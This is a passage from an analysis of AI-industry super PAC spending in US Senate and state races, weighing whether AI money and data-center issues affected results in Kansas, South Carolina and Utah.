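White's list allows a rough comparison of Senate races with and without AI money. Republicans lost in Ohio and Texas, where crypto groups had spent money but she recorded none from AI groups. They also lost in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, where AI groups had spent fairly little. In Kansas they spent $81,000, partly on an ad that praised AI while warning that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit." Marshall, the Republican, might well have lost without the ad, so his defeat doesn't show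 whether it worked, despite White's joke that Kansans "weren't buying it."

South Carolina is the race where AI is most likely to have mattered. Graham received much more AI money than the other Republicans in White's list, and Andrews made data centers part of her attack. Democrats rarely win Senate races there, but they also won in Kansas and Texas that night, so the upset does not need a local explanation. Comparing Graham's vote with those of other South Carolina Republicans on the same ballot, particularly in counties with proposed data centers, would be a better test of AI's effect than Graham's defeat alone.

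The national swing doesn't affect contests within one party, but other factors can. Gomez, for example, faced an ethics inquiry. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, won his state Senate election in June after months of openly defying the Trump administration on AI safety. He also criticized AI super PAC money in his campaign. His victory shows that a Republican could take these positions and still win, but not that they won him votes.

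The industry's money may have had its clearest effect on what candidates talked about. Andrews could attack Graham over data centers partly because a super PAC created to promote them was paying for Graham's ads. If voters had been indifferent to AI, as most were to crypto in 2024, that connection would have helped her little. Candidates whom strategists had advised to avoid AI can now point to Andrews, who campaigned against her industry-backed opponent's support for data centers and won, even if the swing to her party deserves most of the credit.
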